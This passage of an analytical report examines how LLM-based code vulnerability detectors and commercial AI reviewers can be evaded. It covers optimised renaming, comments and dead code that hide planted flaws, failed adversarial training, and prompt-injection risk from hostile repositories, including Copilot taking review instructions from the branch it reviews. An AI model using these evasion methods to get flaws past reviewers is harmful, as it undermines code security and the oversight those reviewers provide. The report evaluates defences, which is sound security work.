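The training raised the number of vulnerabilities found from 15 to 1,236 when the attacker could only insert disabled blocks, but it made the detector much worse when the attacker could only rename a variable. An attacker who can choose between the two therefore uses renaming. Complete resistance rose about thirtyfold, from 0.13% to 3.88%, which still amounts to less than 1% of the vulnerable functions in the benchmark.

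Meanwhile, recall on unaltered code fell from 31.0% to 24.7%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many of the flaws come from attackers. Let a be the share of vulnerable functions submitted by someone who can try all five edits, and suppose the rest are honest mistakes in ordinary code. Per 5,000 vulnerable functions, the hardened model finds more than the original only if

$$1236(1-a)+48a \;>\; 1552(1-a)+2a,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a>\frac{316}{362}\approx 0.87$$

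A team would need to believe that seven out of eight vulnerable functions it receives are deliberate, well-equipped attacks. Few teams have reason to believe that, and one that did would probably not want to rely on a detector that finds 48 in 5,000.

It is also unclear whether the test set excluded the training functions. The study states that these came from a separate part of the benchmark, which should leave fewer than 5,000 functions for testing. Yet the published percentages fit a test on all 5,000, because 89.56%, 16.91%, 68.20% and 3.88% all correspond to whole numbers of functions out of 1,236, which is 24.72% of 5,000. If the test did include training functions, the hardened model's results are too favourable.

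### Why renaming became easier

Nobody has established why training on a set of functions that included renamed ones made renaming a more effective attack. Sun and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning moved the model's decision boundary so that it became more sensitive to names, but this nearly restates the result. The explanations below are also conjecture, though some would be easy to test.

The model may have learned a shortcut from its training data. Every edited function in the data was vulnerable, and all 500 harmless functions appear to have been unaltered. The inserted comments, macros and blocks also had the same wording each time around the optimised part. A model could therefore learn to treat these insertions as a sign of vulnerability without examining the code more closely, and it would keep doing so when the attacker changed the optimised part. This shortcut would not work on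 renamed variables, which have no fixed wording around them.

This would explain the near-perfect protection against comments and disabled blocks. It fits less well with unreachable branches, which also had fixed wording but still hid 68.2% of the vulnerabilities. Applying the five edits to harmless functions would show whether this explanation is right. If the hardened model flagged the edited functions, it would have learned to detect the attack rather than the vulnerability.

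Sun and colleagues attribute the fall in ordinary recall to an over-correction towards the "vulnerable" label on suspicious-looking code, but a model with that bias would not miss more vulnerabilities in ordinary code. It seems more likely that the model became biased towards "harmless" whenever nothing had been inserted. Many of its remaining detections might then be only just above the decision threshold, where a well-chosen name could reverse them.

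The third possibility is that the search worked better the second time. Such searches are erratic. On the original Llama, text borrowed from the Qwen model and placed in comments hid 64.5% of vulnerabilities, while text optimised for Llama itself hid only 42.0%. A perfect search would have done at least as well as the borrowed text. The original model may therefore have been more vulnerable to renaming than the measured 43.5%, and the true increase may be smaller than 46 points.

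The same doubt applies to the encouraging 0.2% for comments on the hardened Llama, which came from one search with one random start. When Sun and colleagues recorded the search on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the loss for renaming fell steadily from 2.9 to about 1.3, but the loss for comments stalled at about 4.7. It would be worth trying several more starts, and the Qwen text as well, before concluding that attacks through comments don't work on the hardened Llama.

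Still, the renaming result alone shows that the defence failed. A weak search can overstate a detector's robustness but not understate it, because every evasion it finds is real. If renaming success had stayed at 43.5% and the edits had worked independently, complete resistance would have reached about 15%, or some 184 functions.

### False alarms and odd names

All 5,000 functions in the benchmark are vulnerable, so complete resistance means little without the false-positive rate. Sun and colleagues report that rate for five of the original models.

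| Detector | Recall, no attack | False-positive rate | Complete resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 11.0% | at most 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 16.8% | 0.13% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.2% | 13.0% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 70.0% | 0.12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 54.4% | 56.0% |

CodeAstra flags harmless code as often as vulnerable code, so its 69% recall is not evidence that it recognises vulnerabilities. GPT-5-mini flags vulnerable code about 19 points more often than harmless code, the largest difference among the five detectors. But it still flags more than half of harmless functions. At PrimeVul's ratio of harmless to vulnerable code, it would raise about 24 false alarms for every vulnerability it found. Its resistance may come partly from flagging so much code, although CodeAstra shows that flagging a lot of code doesn't guarantee resistance.

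Sun and colleagues also applied the edits to harmless functions that the detectors had labelled correctly, and every label stayed the same. They take this as evidence that the attack targets vulnerabilities rather than just scrambling the labels. But these functions were already labelled "benign", and the text was optimised to produce that answer, so the labels were very unlikely to change. Applying the edits to the false alarms would have been more informative. If the 350 harmless functions that CodeAstra flagged had also turned "benign", the text would be suppressing alarms in general, whether or not the code was vulnerable.

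The hardened Llama has no measured false-positive rate. Its lower recall suggests it does not flag ordinary code more often, but it may well flag any harmless function that contains a comment or macro resembling those in its training data. Until someone measures that, the gain from 2 to 48 functions is hard to interpret.

The attack's optimised names look odd, and a human reviewer would probably ask about them. The attacker needs these names because random ones hid only about 7% to 30% of the vulnerabilities. It is unclear from the study how well the attack would work if the names had to look ordinary. The researchers also checked only syntax and compilation. Most of the renamed functions that no longer compiled failed because of clashes with names from standard libraries.

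### Larger models

Llama 3.1 8B was released in 2024 and was small even then. GPT-5-mini's results suggest that newer models may resist such edits better, but nobody hardened GPT-5-mini or attacked it directly. No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a much larger vulnerability detector on rewritten code and then tested it against new attacks.

The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters for tasks such as recognising spam and judging film reviews. Their attack appended ten optimised tokens to the text. In each round of training, they attacked the current model, added 200 new examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. This full form of adversarial training worked much better than Llama's single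 round on old examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate of a new attack from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary text usually held steady or improved.

The protection depended on where the attacker put the text. When Howe and colleagues moved it from the end to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. Size therefore helped in these experiments when the attack changed slightly, but not when it changed a lot. Llama's failure was different because its training had included renaming. Repeated rounds with new names each time might have prevented that failure, though they could also have reduced ordinary recall further.

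Howe and colleagues also found that, for a model of a given size, when the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double to keep the same success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and the researchers think it could eventually pass to the defender if the trend continues. However, their spam classifiers were at least 98% accurate before adversarial training began. Robust training cannot protect detections that a model never made, and Llama had found only 31% of the vulnerabilities before anyone attacked it.

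## How far AI security review of code can be relied on

Commercial AI reviewers now run on much stronger models than the Llama detector that Sun and colleagues hardened. Most only comment on a change, but GitHub's can approve one if an administrator allows it. To help with honest mistakes, a reviewer has to catch many flaws in ordinary code without too many false alarms. To stop a hostile contributor, it also has to catch flaws rewritten to avoid detection. At GPT-5-mini's published error rates, a reviewer would find about seven of ten planted flaws as first written and about four after they were rewritten, while flagging some 5,400 harmless functions. Other checks, such as static analysis and running the code, catch some flaws that a model misses but miss others.

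### What the tools do in late 2026

A project on GitHub can require one or more approvals before anyone merges a pull request. Copilot code review, GitHub's AI reviewer, normally leaves comments, which don't count as approvals. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot approve changes, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is in preview and off by default. When it is on, Copilot's approval counts the same as a colleague's, so a project that requires only one approval could merge a change that no second person has read. Administrators can restrict the option to certain files, and a new commit cancels the approval.

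GitHub is cautious with its AI security alerts. They are informational and never block a merge, according to *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026). By contrast, GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection* lets a project block a merge when a required scanning tool raises an alert of a chosen severity.

Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a service in which several agents look for different kinds of problems and a further step checks their findings. The service posts comments and never blocks a merge itself, but it publishes the number of findings at each severity, which a team can use to set up its own blocking rule. *Check Run and merge gating*, from the smaller vendor Qodex, documents a built-in option to block merges only for verified findings above a chosen severity.

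Some tools also run the code. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security*, the product tries to reproduce a suspected vulnerability in an isolated environment before reporting it. OpenAI says that in a suitable environment it can also produce a working proof of concept that demonstrates the flaw is exploitable. It then proposes a patch for people to review. Anthropic likewise promises in *Claude Security* that the service checks every finding before reporting it and that no patch is applied without human approval.

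The makers give some warnings about hostile code. The most direct is in Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities*, which documents a plugin version of the scanner. The plugin is for code that the team controls. It treats text in the code as material to review, not instructions, but Anthropic says this "isn't a defense against a hostile repository". Microsoft (2026) warns more broadly that AI reviewers put titles, descriptions and comments from untrusted people into the model's prompt and then act on the model's output.

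Copilot has a weakness because it takes a project's review instructions from the branch under review, so a contributor can change them in the same pull request as the code. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions. It is unclear how far such instructions could suppress a security finding, but a project that lets Copilot approve changes should at least require human approval for changes to the instruction files. The reviewer described in Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* has a safer design, because a project's guidance file can add checks but cannot exclude a class of vulnerability from review.

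### Robustness figures from older models

Most published robustness figures are for older models than these products use. The newest model in Sun and colleagues' experiment is a version of GPT-5-mini from August 2025, whereas Claude Security now uses Claude Mythos, which Anthropic calls its most capable model for cyber security. Thornton's test included the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but only with fixed comments on 100 short programs. Newer models may be much harder to mislead, but figures for older models cannot establish that.

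*SoK*, a survey from December 2025, compared several widely used models. It gave six general-purpose language models a written prompt and a sample of vulnerable and harmless C and C++ functions from Big-Vul, and also tested UniXcoder after fine-tuning it on the same dataset. It then applied six kinds of edit to the code, including misleading renaming, code that appears to make an input safe but doesn't, and macros that falsely suggest safety.

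Renaming and fake safety checks misled all the models, but the macros mostly did not. Accuracy fell by an average of about 4% for GPT-4o, 6% for UniXcoder and 19% for both Gemini and Llama 4. These are relative changes, so a 19% fall would lower an accuracy of 65% to about 53%. The table shows the average changes for each language under four of the edits.

| Model | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −6.3% | +6.7% |
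| UniXcoder | −2.5% | −6.9% |
| Qwen3 | −17.3% | −10.6% |
| Claude 4 | −17.4% | −19.3% |
| Llama 4 | −21.7% | −20.3% |
| Gemini | −29.1% | −31.5% |

The small average change in GPT-4o's accuracy is weak evidence that it is robust. Its accuracy fell on C and rose on C++, and the researchers attribute the small change largely to its low accuracy before one of the edits, which left less room for it to drop. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, an attacker who could choose among five edits hid 87% of the vulnerabilities that GPT-4o had found.

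UniXcoder's result may be misleading too. It had the best F1 score on unaltered code, about 0.85, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the language models. But an earlier evaluation found that UniXcoder's high score on Big-Vul depended heavily on indentation. If the survey's version had learned the same shortcut, edits that didn't change the indentation would hardly have affected its predictions.

Not every loss of accuracy is an evasion. One of the edits made Qwen3, Claude 4 and Gemini more likely to answer "vulnerable" and the other models more likely to answer "harmless". Misleading comments like those in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's experiment can also sway language-model reviewers, although conventional analysers and human readers can still detect the flaws.

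### Honest mistakes and planted flaws

When developers introduce vulnerabilities by accident, such as by forgetting a length check, they aren't trying to evade the detector. A team can therefore use an AI reviewer's recall on similar code to estimate how many of these mistakes it will catch, and its false-positive rate to estimate how much work it will create. The reviewer's susceptibility to strange variable names matters little if nobody is trying to exploit it.

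A hostile contributor chooses code that the reviewer is likely to miss, so recall on ordinary code is only a starting point, and complete resistance matters too. Hostile and ordinary contributions can overlap. For example, a developer who keeps editing flagged code until the warning disappears is running a crude version of the attacker's search, even if they don't mean to hide anything.

Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, and an attacker has planted flaws in ten of them. With GPT-5-mini's recall, complete resistance and false-positive rate from Sun and colleagues' experiment, the expected results are:

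$$10\times0.736\approx7.4,\qquad 7.4\times0.560\approx4.1,\qquad 9{,}990\times0.544\approx5{,}435$$

The AI reviewer finds about seven of the planted flaws in the original code and about four after the code is rewritten to evade detection. It also raises roughly 5,400 false alarms in each case.

This example assumes that the other 9,990 functions are harmless, that the planted flaws are about as hard to find as those in the benchmark, and that the model judges each function once, without seeing the rest of the project. It also assumes that the attacker can pick the best of the five edits for each function, using text prepared on another model. The false-positive rate comes from only 500 functions, so the number of false alarms could plausibly be between 5,000 and 5,900. Commercial products give the model more context and check its findings, which should reduce false alarms, so the example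 does not predict their performance.

Under these assumptions, the alarms help somewhat in finding honest mistakes. If the ten flaws were accidents, someone who read only the flagged functions would read 54% of the code and find 74% of the flaws. If an attacker had planted the flaws and rewritten the code to hide them, the same reader would find only 41%. Reading a random 54% of the functions would find more, about 54% of the flaws on average, because after rewriting, the planted flaws are more common among the functions the model passes than among those it flags.

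Reading the 5,435 false alarms would also take about 900 hours at ten minutes each, the limit that Risse and Böhme set when they checked labels by hand. Using the labels to block merges would be impractical too. If errors on different functions were independent, a pull request that changed five harmless functions would have only a 2% chance of passing.

### Static analysis and fuzzing

A conventional static analyser applies explicit rules to a program without running it. It normally ignores comments, so it can catch a flaw that a false comment has hidden from a language model. It also gives the same result every time. Anthropic recommends running such tools alongside its own scanner.

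However, static analysers cover a limited range of flaws. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, reviewed 246 analysers from the research literature and found that together they could detect 161 types of weakness. *SoK* puts the total above 940 categories. Most of the analysers focus on familiar problems such as memory errors and injection, in which untrusted input is executed as a command. The review also found that the flaws these tools report are rarely exploitable and that the tools' test sets are too small for a reliable assessment.

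More drastic rewrites may affect these tools too, since the rule-based scanners in the ZigZag experiment missed most vulnerabilities in a partly rewritten test set. An attacker who knows which analyser a project uses can also plant a type of flaw that it does not cover. Combining an analyser with a language model should still help if the two miss different flaws, but Sun and colleagues did not test such combinations.

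Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for failures. Renaming a variable or adding a comment does not change what the program does, so it cannot hide a flaw from a fuzzer. To trigger the flaw in `read_tag`, the function with the missing length check, a fuzzer would only need to supply an input longer than 16 characters. A sanitiser, which adds checks to the running program, could then detect the write beyond the array even if the program did not crash.

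Hermann and colleagues point out that fuzzing may never reach some parts of a program. If a flaw appears only when a 32-bit number in the input has one exact value, a random input has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering it. Some fuzzers analyse the conditions in the code and calculate inputs that satisfy them, but they do not reach every path either. Fuzzers also need a rule for what counts as a failure, because a function that shows one customer's records to another may run without any error.

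### Demanding a proof

A working exploit is much stronger evidence of a flaw than a model's label, because anyone can run it. A practical test can also expose a false alarm, as it did in the OpenSSL case. Vaughan (2026) reports that false-positive rates fell by 50% during the beta test of Codex Security and attributes the improvement to this kind of validation.

That figure does not measure missed flaws, because the product tries to reproduce only the flaws that its model flags. If a rewrite keeps the model from flagging a function, the product never tests it. A failed attempt to reproduce a flaw does not prove that the code is safe either, since the test environment may lack a necessary component or the model may not find the right input.

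Requiring a second model to confirm each finding can even help an attacker. Suppose a rewrite fools the first model for 30% of flaws and the second for 30%, independently. If the tool reports only what both models accept, the attacker needs to fool just one of them:

$$1-0.7^2=0.51$$

Requiring two models to agree before reporting a vulnerability raises the evasion rate from 30% to 51%, if their errors are independent. If each model also wrongly flags 10% of harmless functions, the false-positive rate falls from 10% to 1%. This suits a team that is looking for honest mistakes and has little time to read alarms, but not one that expects sabotage. A team that expects sabotage could keep a separate list of findings that only one model flagged in code that handles passwords or untrusted input.

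### Human reviewers

GitHub's *Application card* warns that Copilot can miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and advises teams to supplement it with careful human review. Human reviewers have an obvious advantage against some of the attacks in the experiments, such as the odd-looking names Sun and colleagues used, which a style checker might also flag.

That advantage disappears when the edits look ordinary, as NatGVD's did to the people who examined them. But these people were judging the code's style, not searching for vulnerabilities, so the result does not measure how many flaws a human reviewer would miss.

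Hermann and colleagues note that developers' experience and security expertise also affect how well they identify real vulnerabilities from a tool's reports. Penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack the software, can reveal complex flaws, but it is slow and expensive and may miss simple problems that automated tools catch. Specialists' time is therefore probably better used on sensitive parts of a program than on thousands of unsorted alarms.

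### Limiting what an attacker can try

Many of the attacks in earlier sections query the detector repeatedly. Anthropic says a review costs $15 to $25 on average, so the 700 to 1,500 queries that Strike needed for each function would cost $10,500 to $37,500. Strike also needs confidence scores, which a service that returns only comments does not provide.

Restricting access to the model itself also helps. When Sun and colleagues prepared misleading variable names on very small models, the names hid only 6% to 7% of the vulnerabilities that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had found, far fewer than names optimised on that model. GPT-5-mini was harder to attack with names prepared on other models. Preparing them on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 13.4%.

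A limit on submissions protects much less against an attacker who arrives with prepared text. The most effective single edit hid 28.1% of GPT-5-mini's detections, so if the attacker in the example could use only that edit, the reviewer would find about 5.3 of the ten planted flaws. If the attacker could choose among all five edits for each flaw, the reviewer would find 4.1. Limiting the attacker to one attempt per flaw therefore lets the reviewer find about one more of the ten flaws. An attacker can also subscribe to the same commercial product and test the code in a private project, where the target project's limits do not apply.

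Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can produce different findings. A contributor can therefore resubmit flagged code in the hope that a later scan misses the flaw. In response, the team can run several scans and act on a finding from any of them.

Repeated scans probably help less with rewritten code, because they would tend to miss the same flaws each time. When Sun and colleagues varied the setting that controls the randomness of GPT-4o's answers, the attack success rate changed by only 1.8 points. A simple precaution is to keep every alarm open until a person has explained it, even if a later version of the code passes. If an attacker started with flagged code and rewrote it, the original warning would then remain on record.

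### The case for an imperfect reviewer

An AI reviewer that an expert can evade may still stop less skilled attackers. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, random text in a comment hid 13.2% of the vulnerabilities, while optimised text hid 91.5%. An attacker therefore needs some skill or a ready-made tool. However, the attacker can prepare the text once and reuse it in many functions and against several models, which reduces the effort needed for each attack.

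The stronger argument for AI review is that it may find flaws nobody else would. Anthropic argues that rule-based tools often miss mistakes in business logic and access control, which a model may recognise by reading how the parts of a program work together. Anthropic sells an AI review product, but the argument is plausible, and many projects have nobody with the time or expertise to look for these mistakes.

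*SoK* directly compares language models with static analysers on a collection of small programs. Claude 4 had a higher F1 score (0.875) than the other language models and two static analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep. But the programs had a reported average vulnerability rate of 76%. At that rate, a tool that flagged every program would score about 0.86, so Claude 4's score is only weak evidence that it could tell vulnerable programs from safe ones.

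Attackers can use the same models to search for accidental flaws in code. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) predicts that the next generation of models will be particularly effective at exploiting flaws autonomously. If so, unfixed mistakes become more dangerous, and a reviewer that finds even some of them before attackers do is worth having.

This reasoning applies when an AI reviewer's findings add to the existing checks and its false alarms do not take too much time away from them. It does not justify skipping human review when the AI reviewer raises no alarm. If Copilot's approval replaces the only human approval, the attacker no longer has to write code that would look harmless to a person.
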